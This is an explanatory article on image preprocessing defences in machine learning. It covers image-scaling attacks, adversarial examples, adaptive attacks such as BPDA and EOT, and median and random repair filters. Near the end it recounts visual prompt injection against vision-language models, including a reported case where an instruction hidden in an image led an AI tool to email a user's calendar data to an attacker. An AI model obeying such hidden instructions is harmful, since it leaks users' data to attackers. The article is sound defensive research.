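# The security-performance trade-off in preprocessing for machine learning

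## What is preprocessing, and what can a defence there cost?

In machine learning, preprocessing is everything that happens to an input between its arrival and the first layer of the model. For a photograph, this usually means decoding the file, resizing the picture and normalising its colours. Engineers include these steps for practical reasons, mostly to do with what the model can accept, but anyone who can submit an input can try to exploit them. A preprocessing defence is something a defender adds at the same point, such as a blur, a check for tampering, random noise or a second model that redraws the picture. Much of its appeal is that it leaves the model unchanged.

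A defence in preprocessing can also reduce performance. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues described a trade-off between security and performance in resizing. An algorithm that weights every pixel equally is harder to attack, but it runs more slowly and can blur away the structure that a model needs to recognise an object. "Performance" can mean speed, accuracy on benign inputs or faithfulness to the original picture, and a defence can barely affect one of these while severely harming another.

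### From file to prediction

Suppose someone uploads a JPEG photograph of a dog, 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, to a service that labels pictures. A JPEG is a compressed description of an image. A decoder turns it into a grid with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, covers four common decoders (PIL, OpenCV, FFmpeg and DALI) whose different decoding functions output different numbers for the same file.

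Resizing comes next, because many image classifiers accept only one size. VGG19 takes 224 by 224 pixels and Inception V3 takes 299 by 299. Shrinking the dog photograph from 12 million pixels to the 50,176 that VGG19 accepts replaces about 239 source pixels with one, on average. The photograph is also wider than it is tall, so the pipeline must squash, crop or pad it. The pipeline in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) adds black bars to make the image square, then shrinks it.

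The choice of preprocessing can greatly affect accuracy even without an attacker. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared ways of fitting ultrasound images to a model that measures the heads of unborn babies. Squashing the images gave an average error of 49.45 mm, while keeping their proportions and padding the rest gave 16.59 mm on the same images and with the same trained models. Squashing compresses the head along one axis, and every measurement from the squashed images was too small.

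Normalisation then rescales the colour values to bring them into line with the inputs on which the model was pretrained (*Performance is not All You Need*, 2025). The usual method divides each value by 255, subtracts the average for that colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Both the average and the standard deviation come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For red the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, so a red value of 128 becomes (128/255 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 0.07. Finally the model computes a score for each class, and the service reports the class with the highest score, in this case dog.

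Preprocessing in deployment has to match the preprocessing used in training. For this reason, the font classifier's developers run one shared piece of code before every call to the model. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different mobile devices. Compression formats and the cameras' image processing contributed substantially to the differences. Because models are already sensitive to changes in preprocessing, a defence that adds another change can cause errors of its own.

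### Two places to attack

An attacker can target either the preprocessing or the model. An image-scaling attack targets the preprocessing by altering a picture so that it shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, a person who opens the file sees a cat, but TensorFlow's resizing function turns it into a dog, and the model correctly labels the resized image as a dog. The attack works because many resizing algorithms ignore most of the source pixels. The attacker needs to know only the algorithm and the target size.

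An adversarial example targets the model with small pixel changes that cause an error, while the picture still shows the same thing at every size. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a slightly modified image of a dog that a model confidently classifies as a cat. The attacker creates such an image by exploiting what the model has learned, using either the model itself or a similar one.

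A defence against image-scaling attacks may not stop adversarial examples, or vice versa. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that scaling attacks would succeed even against a network that resisted every adversarial example, because the shrunken image is a perfect picture of the wrong class. Safer resizing does not guarantee protection against adversarial examples, because an attacker can design the pixel changes to survive it.

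### Speed, clean accuracy and fidelity

Slowdown is the easiest drawback to measure. Latency is the time one input takes, and throughput is the number of inputs a system processes per second. Neither means much without the hardware and the input size. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed defences for an AI agent that looks at a mock web-shop page and picks a product. One was a purifier, a generative model that replaces the input with a cleaned version. The original purifier, with 200 denoising steps, took 45.57 seconds for one pass over a page, while a four-step version took 1.05 seconds. The agent pooled four passes for each decision, so running them one after another would take about three minutes with the original and about four seconds with the four-step version.

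Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the whole system, including the defence, gets right. The clean cost is the number of percentage points by which this falls short of the same system's accuracy without the defence. Both versions of the purifier had a clean cost of 3.0 points on the shop pages, so the much slower version was no more accurate. Measuring a small clean cost precisely takes a lot of test data. With only 200 test pages, the 95% interval for the four-step version ran from −0.3 to 6.5 points.

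The comparison should also hold the model constant. Fenaux and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 75.78% for undefended ImageNet models and 71.66% for defended ones, but the models differ in design, so the gap cannot be attributed to the defences alone. *BiRQA* (2026) compares results with and without defences for a single model that judges image quality. The model alone was right on 79.4% of a standard test. This fell to 75.1% when a random flip was applied before the model, 72.0% with a random rotation, and 74.1% with a purifier called DiffPure.

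Fidelity is how closely the processed image matches the original, and the usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For an original S and a processed image P with N colour values each,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( I² / MSE ), where MSE = (1/N) · Σ (Sᵢ − Pᵢ)²

and I is the largest possible value, 255 for ordinary images. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The result is in decibels, and higher means closer. In their study of resizing, Quiring and colleagues treated anything above 25 dB as a strong match between an attacked image and its source, and counted an attack as a failure below 15 dB.

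The formula averages the error over the whole image, so PSNR doesn't show where the damage is. Raising every value by 10 levels gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB, and so does raising 1% of the values by 100 levels. The first change makes the image slightly brighter, but the second may make a price tag unreadable if the affected pixels are its digits.

Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that this situation is common. When they blanked out the photo of the agent's target product, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, about what guessing among five products would give. Blanking another product's photo left accuracy at 93.5%. On a task that asked questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points, against 4.0 for the same purifier at the original resolution. The answers depended on a few strokes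 of lettering. The two runs also pooled different numbers of passes, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not much. PSNR is still useful for comparing settings of one filter, or when a person will look at the result, but it can't replace running the task.

### Robust accuracy and the attacker's budget

Measuring protection requires a limit on the attacker, since an attacker who can change everything could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. The standard limit is the perturbation budget, ε. In its most common version, no colour value may change by more than ε, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels out of 255. Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and 4/255 for ImageNet, following an established benchmark. A change of eight levels looks small, and an image in which every value changes by that much still has a peak signal-to-noise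 ratio of about 30 dB.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system gets right under every manipulation the budget permits. This is very hard to establish by random sampling. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers therefore run an attack that searches for failures and count the inputs the system still gets right. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures, and it can vary widely with the choice of attack. For example, the image-quality model behind DiffPure kept 45.2% accuracy against AutoAttack, which uses the model's internals, and 71.2% against SquareAttack, which only sends queries.

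Carlini and colleagues, who use this budget themselves, call it a highly limited model of real threats. They defend it by arguing that a system that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. The budget also suits scaling attacks poorly, because the attacker changes relatively few pixels, possibly by a lot, and the sensible test is whether a person notices. Quiring and colleagues therefore showed attack images to 36 people as well as computing PSNR.

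### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the manipulation to survive it. Assuming such an attacker follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security that a system should stay safe even when everything about it except a replaceable secret is public. That secret can be random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not the choice of JPEG compression as a filter. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers unaware of the defence to be of very limited use.

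Fenaux and colleagues argue that most real attackers cannot inspect a deployed model. Their experiments with 181 models found that attacks did better when the attacker's practice model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Concealing a defence can therefore help, which gives a company reason to keep it secret. But this is a weak reason to leave out the adaptive test, which measures the protection that remains once attackers know about the defence.

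That test is harder to run than it sounds, because preprocessing can make an attack fail without making the system any safer. Most attacks on models use gradients. For every pixel, the attacker computes which direction of change would raise the model's error, takes a small step that way, trims the total change to the allowed size and repeats, often hundreds of times. JPEG compression, for instance, disrupts this procedure by rounding numbers. The rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the computed gradient is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to step. The harmful images still exist, but the attack fails to find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference that year appeared strong because of effects of this type. They broke six of the seven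 completely and the other partly.

Their tool for steps without a usable gradient is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence when computing the model's output, but swaps in a smooth substitute when computing the slope. Finding a substitute is often trivial. A preprocessing defence g is supposed to leave ordinary images almost as they were, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

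∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

where f is the model. Each slope is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still gets there.

Random defences pose a different problem, since a change that works against one random draw may fail against the next. Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT, deals with this by averaging the gradient over n draws t₁ to tₙ of the random step:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

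The attacker thus looks for a change that works against the defence on average. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method to make adversarial examples that keep working as the viewing angle changes. An attacker can combine the method with BPDA when a step is both random and impossible to differentiate.

Lin and colleagues used both tools on their shopping agent, with a generous budget of 64/255 on one product photo. Against attackers who did not know the defence, robust accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. It fell to 8.3% when attackers used BPDA through the compression, and to 12.1% when they averaged over the noise. These results come from 60 pages, but the drops are well outside the margins of error. Compression reduced clean accuracy by 3.0 points and noise by 3.4, regardless of the attack.

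Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already gone through some adaptive evaluation. They concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated and that each defence needs an attack fitted to it. Fitting an attack remains difficult for purifiers that work in many random steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) identifies memory limits and instability from the randomness as the obstacles.

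### Who pays, and when

Compressing every page at the setting that Lin and colleagues tested would lower a shop's clean accuracy by 3.0 points. That is about 30,000 additional wrong choices per million unmanipulated pages, even in a month without attacks. The defence also adds processing time and removes detail on every input, because it has to treat them all before anyone knows which are hostile. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on manipulated inputs, does most of its computation once, before deployment. A preprocessing defence helps only on manipulated inputs, and the size of the benefit depends on how many there are and how much the attacker knows.

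## Why is fast image resizing open to attack, and what does safer resizing give up?

When an image is shrunk, each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted average of pixels in the larger one. The weights come from a fixed formula and are not learned, so an attacker can work out in advance which source pixels will affect the result. A defender can use the same formula to work out how much protection a safer algorithm would add and how much more data it would have to process. Quiring and colleagues did this analysis in 2020 for three widely used imaging libraries: OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's built-in resizing code.

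### Shrinking as sampling

Take one row of a picture, n pixels long, that has to become a row of n′ pixels. The scaling ratio is β = n/n′. For each output pixel p, the algorithm finds the matching position in the source row, g(p), which is roughly p·β. It centres a window on that position and combines the source pixels inside:

d(p) = Σ w(g(p) − u) · s(u), summed over the source pixels u

Here s is the source row, d is the output row, and w is the kernel, a function that weights each source pixel by its distance from the centre of the window. The kernel width k is the number of source pixels the window covers. Columns work the same way, so a window of width k in both directions covers k² pixels.

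The common algorithms differ mainly in their kernels. Nearest-neighbour scaling has k = 1 and copies the closest source pixel. Bilinear scaling usually has k = 2 and blends the four closest pixels, two along each axis, with more weight on the closer ones. Bicubic scaling fits a smoother curve over four pixels along each axis. Area scaling takes the plain average of the whole β × β block that the output pixel replaces.

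When the kernel is narrow and the scaling ratio is large, the windows leave gaps between them. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, bilinear scaling shrinks a row of nine pixels in steps of 3.5. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six source pixels don't affect the result.

These gaps can distort a picture even without an attack. Suppose a row alternates between black and white pixels, so it looks grey from a distance. If an algorithm keeps every second pixel, the output is solid black or solid white, depending on where the algorithm starts. Engineers call this aliasing. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in it. Below that rate, very different signals can produce the same samples.

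The usual remedy is antialiasing, which smooths away the fine pattern before sampling. The smoothing kernel must be at least as wide as the gap between samples. A kernel two pixels wide is enough at a downscaling ratio of 2, but at a ratio of 10 it leaves most of the image's pixels unused.

### The few pixels that count

Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as targeted aliasing. The attacker writes a second picture into the pixels that the algorithm will sample and leaves the others alone. A person looking at the full-size image sees mostly untouched pixels, while the model receives mostly altered ones. The attack therefore depends on r, the share of source pixels that the algorithm reads, which has a simple upper bound:

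r ≤ (k_h · k_v) / (β_h · β_v)

The subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. When the right-hand side exceeds 1, the windows overlap and some source pixels count more than once.

An attacker usually cannot control k but can raise β by submitting a larger image, and the number of unread pixels grows with the square of this ratio. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), which introduced the attack, noted that larger images leave more room for deception, though an abnormally large one may look suspicious.

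Making such an image can be very easy. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) copied each pixel of a small shark picture into the four pixels of a sloth photograph that TensorFlow's bilinear scaling would read to produce it. The photograph measured 3,744 by 6,660 pixels, so the shark occupied about 1.4% of it. When the photograph was scaled to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception V3, it became the shark. Lohn then added a boat that appeared at 224 by 224, the input size of VGG16, so that the two models would receive different pictures from the same file.

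Quiring and colleagues used a more careful method that looks for the smallest change Δ to a source image S whose shrunken version matches a target T:

minimise Σ Δᵢ², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ τ at every output pixel

The tolerance τ started at one colour level and rose to as many as 50 when the solver found no solution. Scaling is linear, so the attacker can split this large problem into small ones, solving for the columns first and then for the rows.

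### Why equal weights matter

An algorithm can read many pixels and still be easy to attack if only a few of them carry much weight. A short calculation shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the target differs from the shrunken source by D levels at every output pixel, and the windows do not overlap. In each window the attacker needs changes δᵢ with Σ wᵢδᵢ = D, where the weights wᵢ sum to 1. The smallest such change, measured by the sum of squares, alters each pixel in proportion to its weight. Averaged over the whole source image, the squared error is then

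MSE = D² / (β² · Σ wᵢ²)

The table applies this with D = 100 to a picture shrunk from 2,240 × 2,240 to 224 × 224 pixels, so β = 10. Each window is centred halfway between pixels, and the bicubic weights come from the standard curve that TensorFlow uses. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the source and the best attack image, so a higher number means a better-hidden attack.

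| Algorithm | Kernel width k | Source pixels read | Share of the picture | Best attack image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 50,176 | 1% | 28.1 dB |
| Bilinear | 2 | 200,704 | 4% | 22.1 dB |
| Bicubic | 4 | 802,816 | 16% | 24.3 dB |
| Area | 10 | 5,017,600 | 100% | 8.1 dB |

Bicubic scaling reads four times as many pixels as bilinear scaling here, but an attack on it is slightly easier to hide. In each direction, bicubic scaling gives the two middle pixels a weight of 9/16 each and the two outer pixels −1/16 each, so the attacker can concentrate on changing the middle ones.

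With area scaling, every weight is 1/β² and the formula reduces to MSE = D², so the attacker has to change the full-size picture by as much as the shrunken one. For whole-number ratios this is a guarantee, because the average of the squared changes in a block can never be smaller than the square of their average. It limits how closely an attack image can match its source in mean squared error, whatever method the attacker uses, but a viewer might still overlook the changes.

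Quiring and colleagues define an ideal scaling algorithm by the same two properties. It reads every source pixel at least once, so its kernel width k must be at least the scaling ratio β, and it weights all the pixels in a window equally. These requirements create the trade-off between security and performance, because reading every pixel takes time and equal weighting causes blur.

### How much does the blur matter?

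Area scaling visibly blurs thin lines. With β = 10 again, a vertical black line one pixel wide on white paper fills 10 of the 100 pixels in each block it crosses, so area scaling turns it pale grey, about 230 out of 255. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps the line fully black if it falls on a sampled column, which is one position in ten, and otherwise deletes it. So the safer algorithm isn't obviously worse for fine detail.

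Safer scaling may even improve pictures that people will look at. Pillow's documentation rates the downscaling quality of nearest-neighbour at no stars, area averaging (listed as "box") and bilinear at one, bicubic at three, and Lanczos, which has a still wider kernel, at four. Pillow's versions of bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos widen their windows as the downscaling ratio grows.

Safer resizing may still reduce a classifier's accuracy. Lohn ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through two models, with TensorFlow's default scaling and then with antialiasing. Clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.0% for Inception V3 and from 71.3% to 69.0% for VGG16. Lohn thinks blur probably caused the loss, though some of it could come from a mismatch with the resizing used in training. The test compared antialiased bilinear scaling with ordinary bilinear scaling, so it gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy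 would fall with area scaling. The loss of about two points is similar in size to the shopping agent's loss from compression and added noise in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

### What the libraries do

When Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, they found that algorithms with the same name had different kernel widths:

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
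| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

At a ratio of 10, Pillow's bilinear window is 20 pixels wide in each direction, while the other two libraries use 2. Pillow weights the pixels in each window unequally, but its windows overlap heavily, so an attacker who changes a pixel to set one output pixel also disturbs the neighbouring output pixels and has to compensate elsewhere.

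Pillow seems to have this protection because its developers wanted better picture quality. Its predecessor, PIL, used fixed-size windows for bilinear and bicubic resizing. Pillow widened them in version 2.7.0, a change its performance page describes as a fix. The release notes for that version say that the old results were close to nearest-neighbour in quality. They also recommend nearest-neighbour, the least secure option, to anyone content with that quality, because it is much faster.

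Fixed kernels are also easier to attack at certain scaling ratios. OpenCV centres its windows at g(p) = (p + 0.5)·β − 0.5, where β is the scaling ratio and output pixels are counted from zero. If β is an odd whole number, every window is centred on a source pixel. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all give zero weight to pixels at other whole-number distances from the centre, so the algorithm copies one pixel per window, as nearest-neighbour scaling does. An attacker facing bilinear scaling to 224 × 224 pixels could submit an image of 2,464 × 2,464 instead of 2,240 × 2,240, raising the ratio from 10 to 11. By the earlier formula, the best attack image would improve from 22.1 to 29.0 dB. In the TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined, every whole-number ratio had this effect, including 10. The worked example in TensorFlow's July 2024 documentation fits OpenCV's formula,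 so an attacker targeting TensorFlow probably now needs an odd ratio too.

Some defaults have improved since 2020. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *Resize* now uses bilinear scaling with antialiasing by default. Before version 0.17 of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, the default applied antialiasing to Pillow images but not to tensors, the number arrays that models work on. The same line of code could therefore be fairly safe or quite unsafe, depending on how the image had been loaded.

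TensorFlow's documentation still lists bilinear scaling without antialiasing as the default. Turning antialiasing on widens the kernel in proportion to the scaling ratio, as Pillow does, and area scaling always antialiases. Keras 3, a popular interface for building models, also leaves antialiasing off by default, according to Posit's documentation for the R version. The tutorial for the OpenCV 5 pre-release recommends area scaling for shrinking images but lists bilinear as the default. Developers who use these functions have to select the safer behaviour themselves, and nearest-neighbour scaling remains vulnerable in TensorFlow and PyTorch even with antialiasing on.

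### What happened when people looked

Quiring and colleagues paired each of 600 source photographs from ImageNet with a random target image of a different class. The scaling ratios ran from 2 to 10, with 120 photographs in each of five bands. An attack succeeded only if VGG19 assigned the shrunken image to the target's class, judged by its five highest-scoring classes, and people did not notice the target in the full-size image.

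The first condition was easy to meet in all three libraries. Even for Pillow's bilinear scaling, where the solver couldn't always find a solution, the attack succeeded 87% of the time. An attacker can still choose what the model receives when the kernel is wide, but the necessary changes to the image are large enough to be visible.

To test the second condition, 36 people looked at three attack images from each band and marked which of three classes they could see: the source's, the target's or an unrelated one. An image passed only if the participant chose the source's class alone. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, most images passed at ratios above 5. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, participants spotted the target every time. The options included the target's class, so someone glancing at an ordinary upload would probably notice less.

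Quiring and colleagues then designed attacks on the safer algorithms. Against Pillow, at ratios between 4 and 5, they allowed two pixels to change freely and the rest by at most 10 levels. The attack failed on all 120 image pairs for bilinear scaling. It worked on one pair for bicubic scaling, but that image had obvious traces of the target.

Two attack strategies against area scaling controlled the shrunken picture every time. One spread small changes over each block, and the other set pixels to 0 or 255 until the block's average reached the target value. Both largely overwrote the source, leaving average similarities of 8.6 dB and 6.7 dB respectively, well below the 15 dB cut-off. The first result is close to the 8.1 dB that the formula gives for D = 100, which suggests that a random pair of photographs differs by nearly 100 levels. The second is lower because squaring gives more weight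 to large changes concentrated in fewer pixels, and that strategy typically changed about half of all pixels.

An attacker can reduce D by picking a source that already resembles the target. In the 100 best pairs, the PSNR rose to 16 dB and 12 dB. The higher figure is just above the cut-off, but Quiring and colleagues could still see the target in every image. An attacker who adds only a small object can keep the PSNR high, but with area scaling they must still change that part of the picture as much as they want the model's input to change.

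A viewer can still miss a pattern even when many pixels contribute to it. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes, such as foliage, with written instructions worked into the texture. They counted an attack as successful when a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, missed the text at 512 × 512 pixels but read it at 64 × 64. They used Lanczos scaling, whose kernel at this ratio is wide enough to cover every source pixel in both OpenCV and Pillow. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models, but only 6.85% when the smaller image was 224 × 224. The results show that an image's meaning can change with its size even when the scaler reads every pixel, at least under extreme shrinking. The test relied on the models' answers, so it doesn't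 establish that people would miss the text.

The original weakness also affects newer systems, not just the older classifiers. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and other products. The hidden content was an instruction to the model. In the command-line attack, this instruction made the system email a user's calendar data to the attacker, helped by a setting that approved such actions without asking. The researchers first sent test images containing checkerboards, circles and slanted edges to identify each product's scaling algorithm from the distortions in the result.

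Trail of Bits argues that looking for the least vulnerable algorithm is not a robust defence and recommends limiting the size of uploads instead. Quiring and colleagues, by contrast, recommend area scaling where its uniform weighting causes no problems later. The objection from Trail of Bits is sound for names such as "bilinear", which can mean very different things in different libraries. It is weaker against area scaling, because the averaging itself provides the protection. Even so, a developer would have to confirm that no earlier step shrinks the image with an unsafe algorithm.

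### Why traces can still spoil a prediction

Safer scaling can stop the model from predicting the attacker's chosen class, but the model may still give the wrong answer. Area scaling averages the altered pixels with the rest instead of removing them. If an attacker prepares an image for bilinear scaling with k = 2 and the defender uses area scaling, the altered pixels make up k²/β² of each block, where β is the scaling ratio. The output is roughly the original picture with a faint copy of the target over it. The copy has 4% strength at a ratio of 10 and 25% at a ratio of 4. Quiring and colleagues found that these remnants no longer produced the target's class, but the model did not always recover the original one.

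In Lohn's experiment, the attack images were 2,000 pixels on each side and hid a 299-pixel picture, so about 9% of their pixels belonged to the hidden picture. Without antialiasing, Inception V3 recognised the hidden picture in 86.6% of cases and the visible photograph in 0.2%. Antialiasing cut recognition of the hidden picture to 0.3% and raised recognition of the visible photograph to 82.1%, which was still 2.9 points below the 85.0% that the same setup achieved on clean images.

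VGG16 never recognised the hidden picture in the attack images, which were made for a different input size. But with default scaling, stray pixels from the hidden picture reduced its accuracy on the visible photographs from 71.3% to 34.3%. Antialiasing brought accuracy back up to 67.7%. An attacker who only wants the model to fail can therefore do considerable harm without knowing the exact target size, as long as the scaling is unsafe. Quiring and colleagues proposed filters that remove the traces themselves by repairing the vulnerable pixels before resizing.

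### How much slower is safer resizing?

In the example with a ratio of 10, area scaling reads 100 times as many pixels as nearest-neighbour scaling but takes less than 100 times as long, because processors fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. At three bytes per pixel, nearest-neighbour scaling needs one pixel every 30 bytes, so it fetches every block in each row it uses. It uses one row in ten, so it moves about 10% of the image through memory to obtain 1% of the pixels. Area scaling reads the image in order, which processors do efficiently.

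The number of reads also depends on the order of the calculation. At this ratio, a bilinear window in Pillow covers 20 × 20 pixels, so computing each output pixel separately would take about 20 million reads. Libraries such as Pillow and OpenCV resize horizontally first and then vertically, which reduces the total to about 11 million.

Published measurements show that safer resizing is slower, but give little detail on how much slower. Quiring and colleagues timed 2,000 images on an Intel Xeon server processor and found a notable overhead for area scaling compared with nearest-neighbour, though they show it only in a chart with a logarithmic scale. Lohn writes that antialiasing can be "orders of magnitude slower for large images" but gives no timings. In Pillow's comparison table, nearest-neighbour has five stars for speed, area averaging four, bilinear three, bicubic two and Lanczos one.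 By that rating, area averaging, which has the strongest security guarantee, is also the fastest of the safer algorithms.

The quality of the code can affect speed as much as the choice of algorithm, so a safe resize may be slow because the library is slow. According to Pillow's performance page, the image-processing program ImageMagick was about 20 times slower than the graphics library Skia at comparable high-quality resizing. Pillow 2.7.0 roughly doubled the speed of its wide-kernel downscaling.

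For a fixed output size, nearest-neighbour scaling does the same amount of work however large the upload is, while the work for area scaling grows with the number of source pixels. For the 4,000 × 3,000 dog photograph, area scaling would read 12 million pixels and nearest-neighbour scaling about 50,000. But a service that decodes the whole JPEG has already produced those 12 million pixels, so area scaling adds a pass to work that already grows with image size.

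The extra time safer resizing takes often matters less because the model itself takes so long to run. Quiring and colleagues consider scaling overhead minimal when training large neural networks, and even their repair filters took only a little over a tenth as long as one pass through VGG19. The slowdown matters more for a small model or a device that must respond in real time. In their 2023 paper, Quiring and colleagues suggest that such systems might prefer to keep the fast algorithm and check each image once for signs of an attack.

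## What does it cost to clean, detect or refuse images before resizing?

A service can keep a fast but unsafe scaler and deal with attacks before resizing, by repairing the pixels the scaler will read, testing each upload for signs of tampering, or restricting the uploads it accepts. Repair slightly alters every image, while testing leaves accepted images unchanged but sometimes rejects a legitimate one.

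### Repairing the pixels that the scaler reads

An image-scaling attack has to change the pixels that the scaler will read, and the defender can work out which ones those are as easily as the attacker can. The selective median filter, which Quiring and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this fact to repair images before scaling. Given the scaling algorithm and the target size, the filter lists the set P of source pixels that the scaler will use. Around each pixel p in P, it takes a window of 2β_h by 2β_v pixels, where β_h and β_v are the horizontal and vertical scaling ratios. It leaves out all other members of P in that window, since an attacker may have altered them too, and replaces p with the median of the remaining values. The ordinary scaler then runs on the repaired image.

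The median resists tampering because a few extreme values hardly move it. Nine neighbouring pixels, one at each grey level from 96 to 104, have a median and an average of 100. If an attacker sets the three darkest to 250, the average jumps to 151, but the median rises only to 103. To give the median a chosen value, the attacker must change about half the pixels in the window on average. This resistance is an advantage over area scaling, which leaves a faint copy of the hidden picture.

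The filter examines every pixel in every window, so its running time grows in proportion to |P| · β_h · β_v, where |P| is the number of pixels in P. For a fixed output size and a narrow kernel, |P| stays the same as uploads get larger, but the windows grow in both directions. Doubling the scaling ratio therefore quadruples the work, which an attacker could exploit by sending very large images. When nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 to 224 × 224 pixels, P contains 50,176 pixels and each window covers 400. The filter then examines about 20 million values, four times the number of pixels in the original picture. OpenCV's bilinear scaling reads four times as many pixels at this ratio, which raises the total to about 80 million.

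The filter also relies on clean neighbouring pixels to make repairs. OpenCV's bicubic scaling reads 16% of the pixels at a ratio of 10, leaving 84% for repairs, but it reads 44% at a ratio of 6, leaving 56%. However, attacks are easier to see at lower ratios.

Quiring and colleagues offer a faster variant, the selective random filter, for systems where the median filter is too slow. It uses the same windows and leaves out the same pixels, but copies one randomly chosen neighbour into p. A random draw takes the same time for any window size, so the running time is O(|P|) regardless of the scaling ratio. In the nearest-neighbour example, the filter makes about 50,000 draws instead of examining 20 million values.

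The drawback of random draws is that they add noise. Where a window straddles the edge between a dark roof and a bright sky, the median takes a value from whichever side fills more of the window, while random draws scatter dark and bright pixels along the edge. The same image can also come out differently each time it is processed.

### What the recovery figures measure

Quiring and colleagues tested both filters on unmodified photographs and on attack images that had fooled the model and looked convincing at full size. After either filter, the model assigned no attack image to the target's class. The table shows how often VGG19 still gave the expected prediction.

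| Scaler | Median filter, attack images | Median filter, unmodified images | Random filter, attack images | Random filter, unmodified images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCV nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 100.0% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| TensorFlow nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
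| TensorFlow bilinear | 100.0% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| TensorFlow bicubic | 100.0% | 99.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 90.4% |

For an attack image, the expected prediction is the one VGG19 gives for the original source photograph, even if that prediction is wrong. The figures for unmodified images also seem to measure agreement with VGG19's own predictions, rather than clean accuracy against the true labels.

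The agreement rates may still limit how much accuracy the filters can lose on clean images. If agreement means the same top class, accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that changed, so it falls by at most 1.1 percentage points with the median filter and 10.9 with the random filter. But when Quiring and colleagues judge whether an attack has succeeded, they accept a match among the five highest-scoring classes, and they don't specify whether that looser rule applies here. If it does, accuracy could fall by more than these amounts.

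The random filter did best with bilinear scaling, probably because bilinear scaling averages several random draws. Nearest-neighbour scaling passes on the noise from each draw in full. When a window is centred halfway between pixels, bilinear scaling averages four draws equally, which cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. Bicubic scaling uses sixteen pixels but gives most of the weight to four, and some of its weights are negative, so it cuts the variance only to about 41% of its original value. Its scores fall between those of the other two.

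On the server processor in these tests, both filters were almost ten times faster than one pass through VGG19. Filtering would take a larger share of the total time with a smaller model, or if the model ran on a graphics card and the filter did not. The median filter's share would also be larger for big uploads. Even with nearest-neighbour scaling, it would examine about 48 million values for the 4,000 × 3,000 dog photograph.

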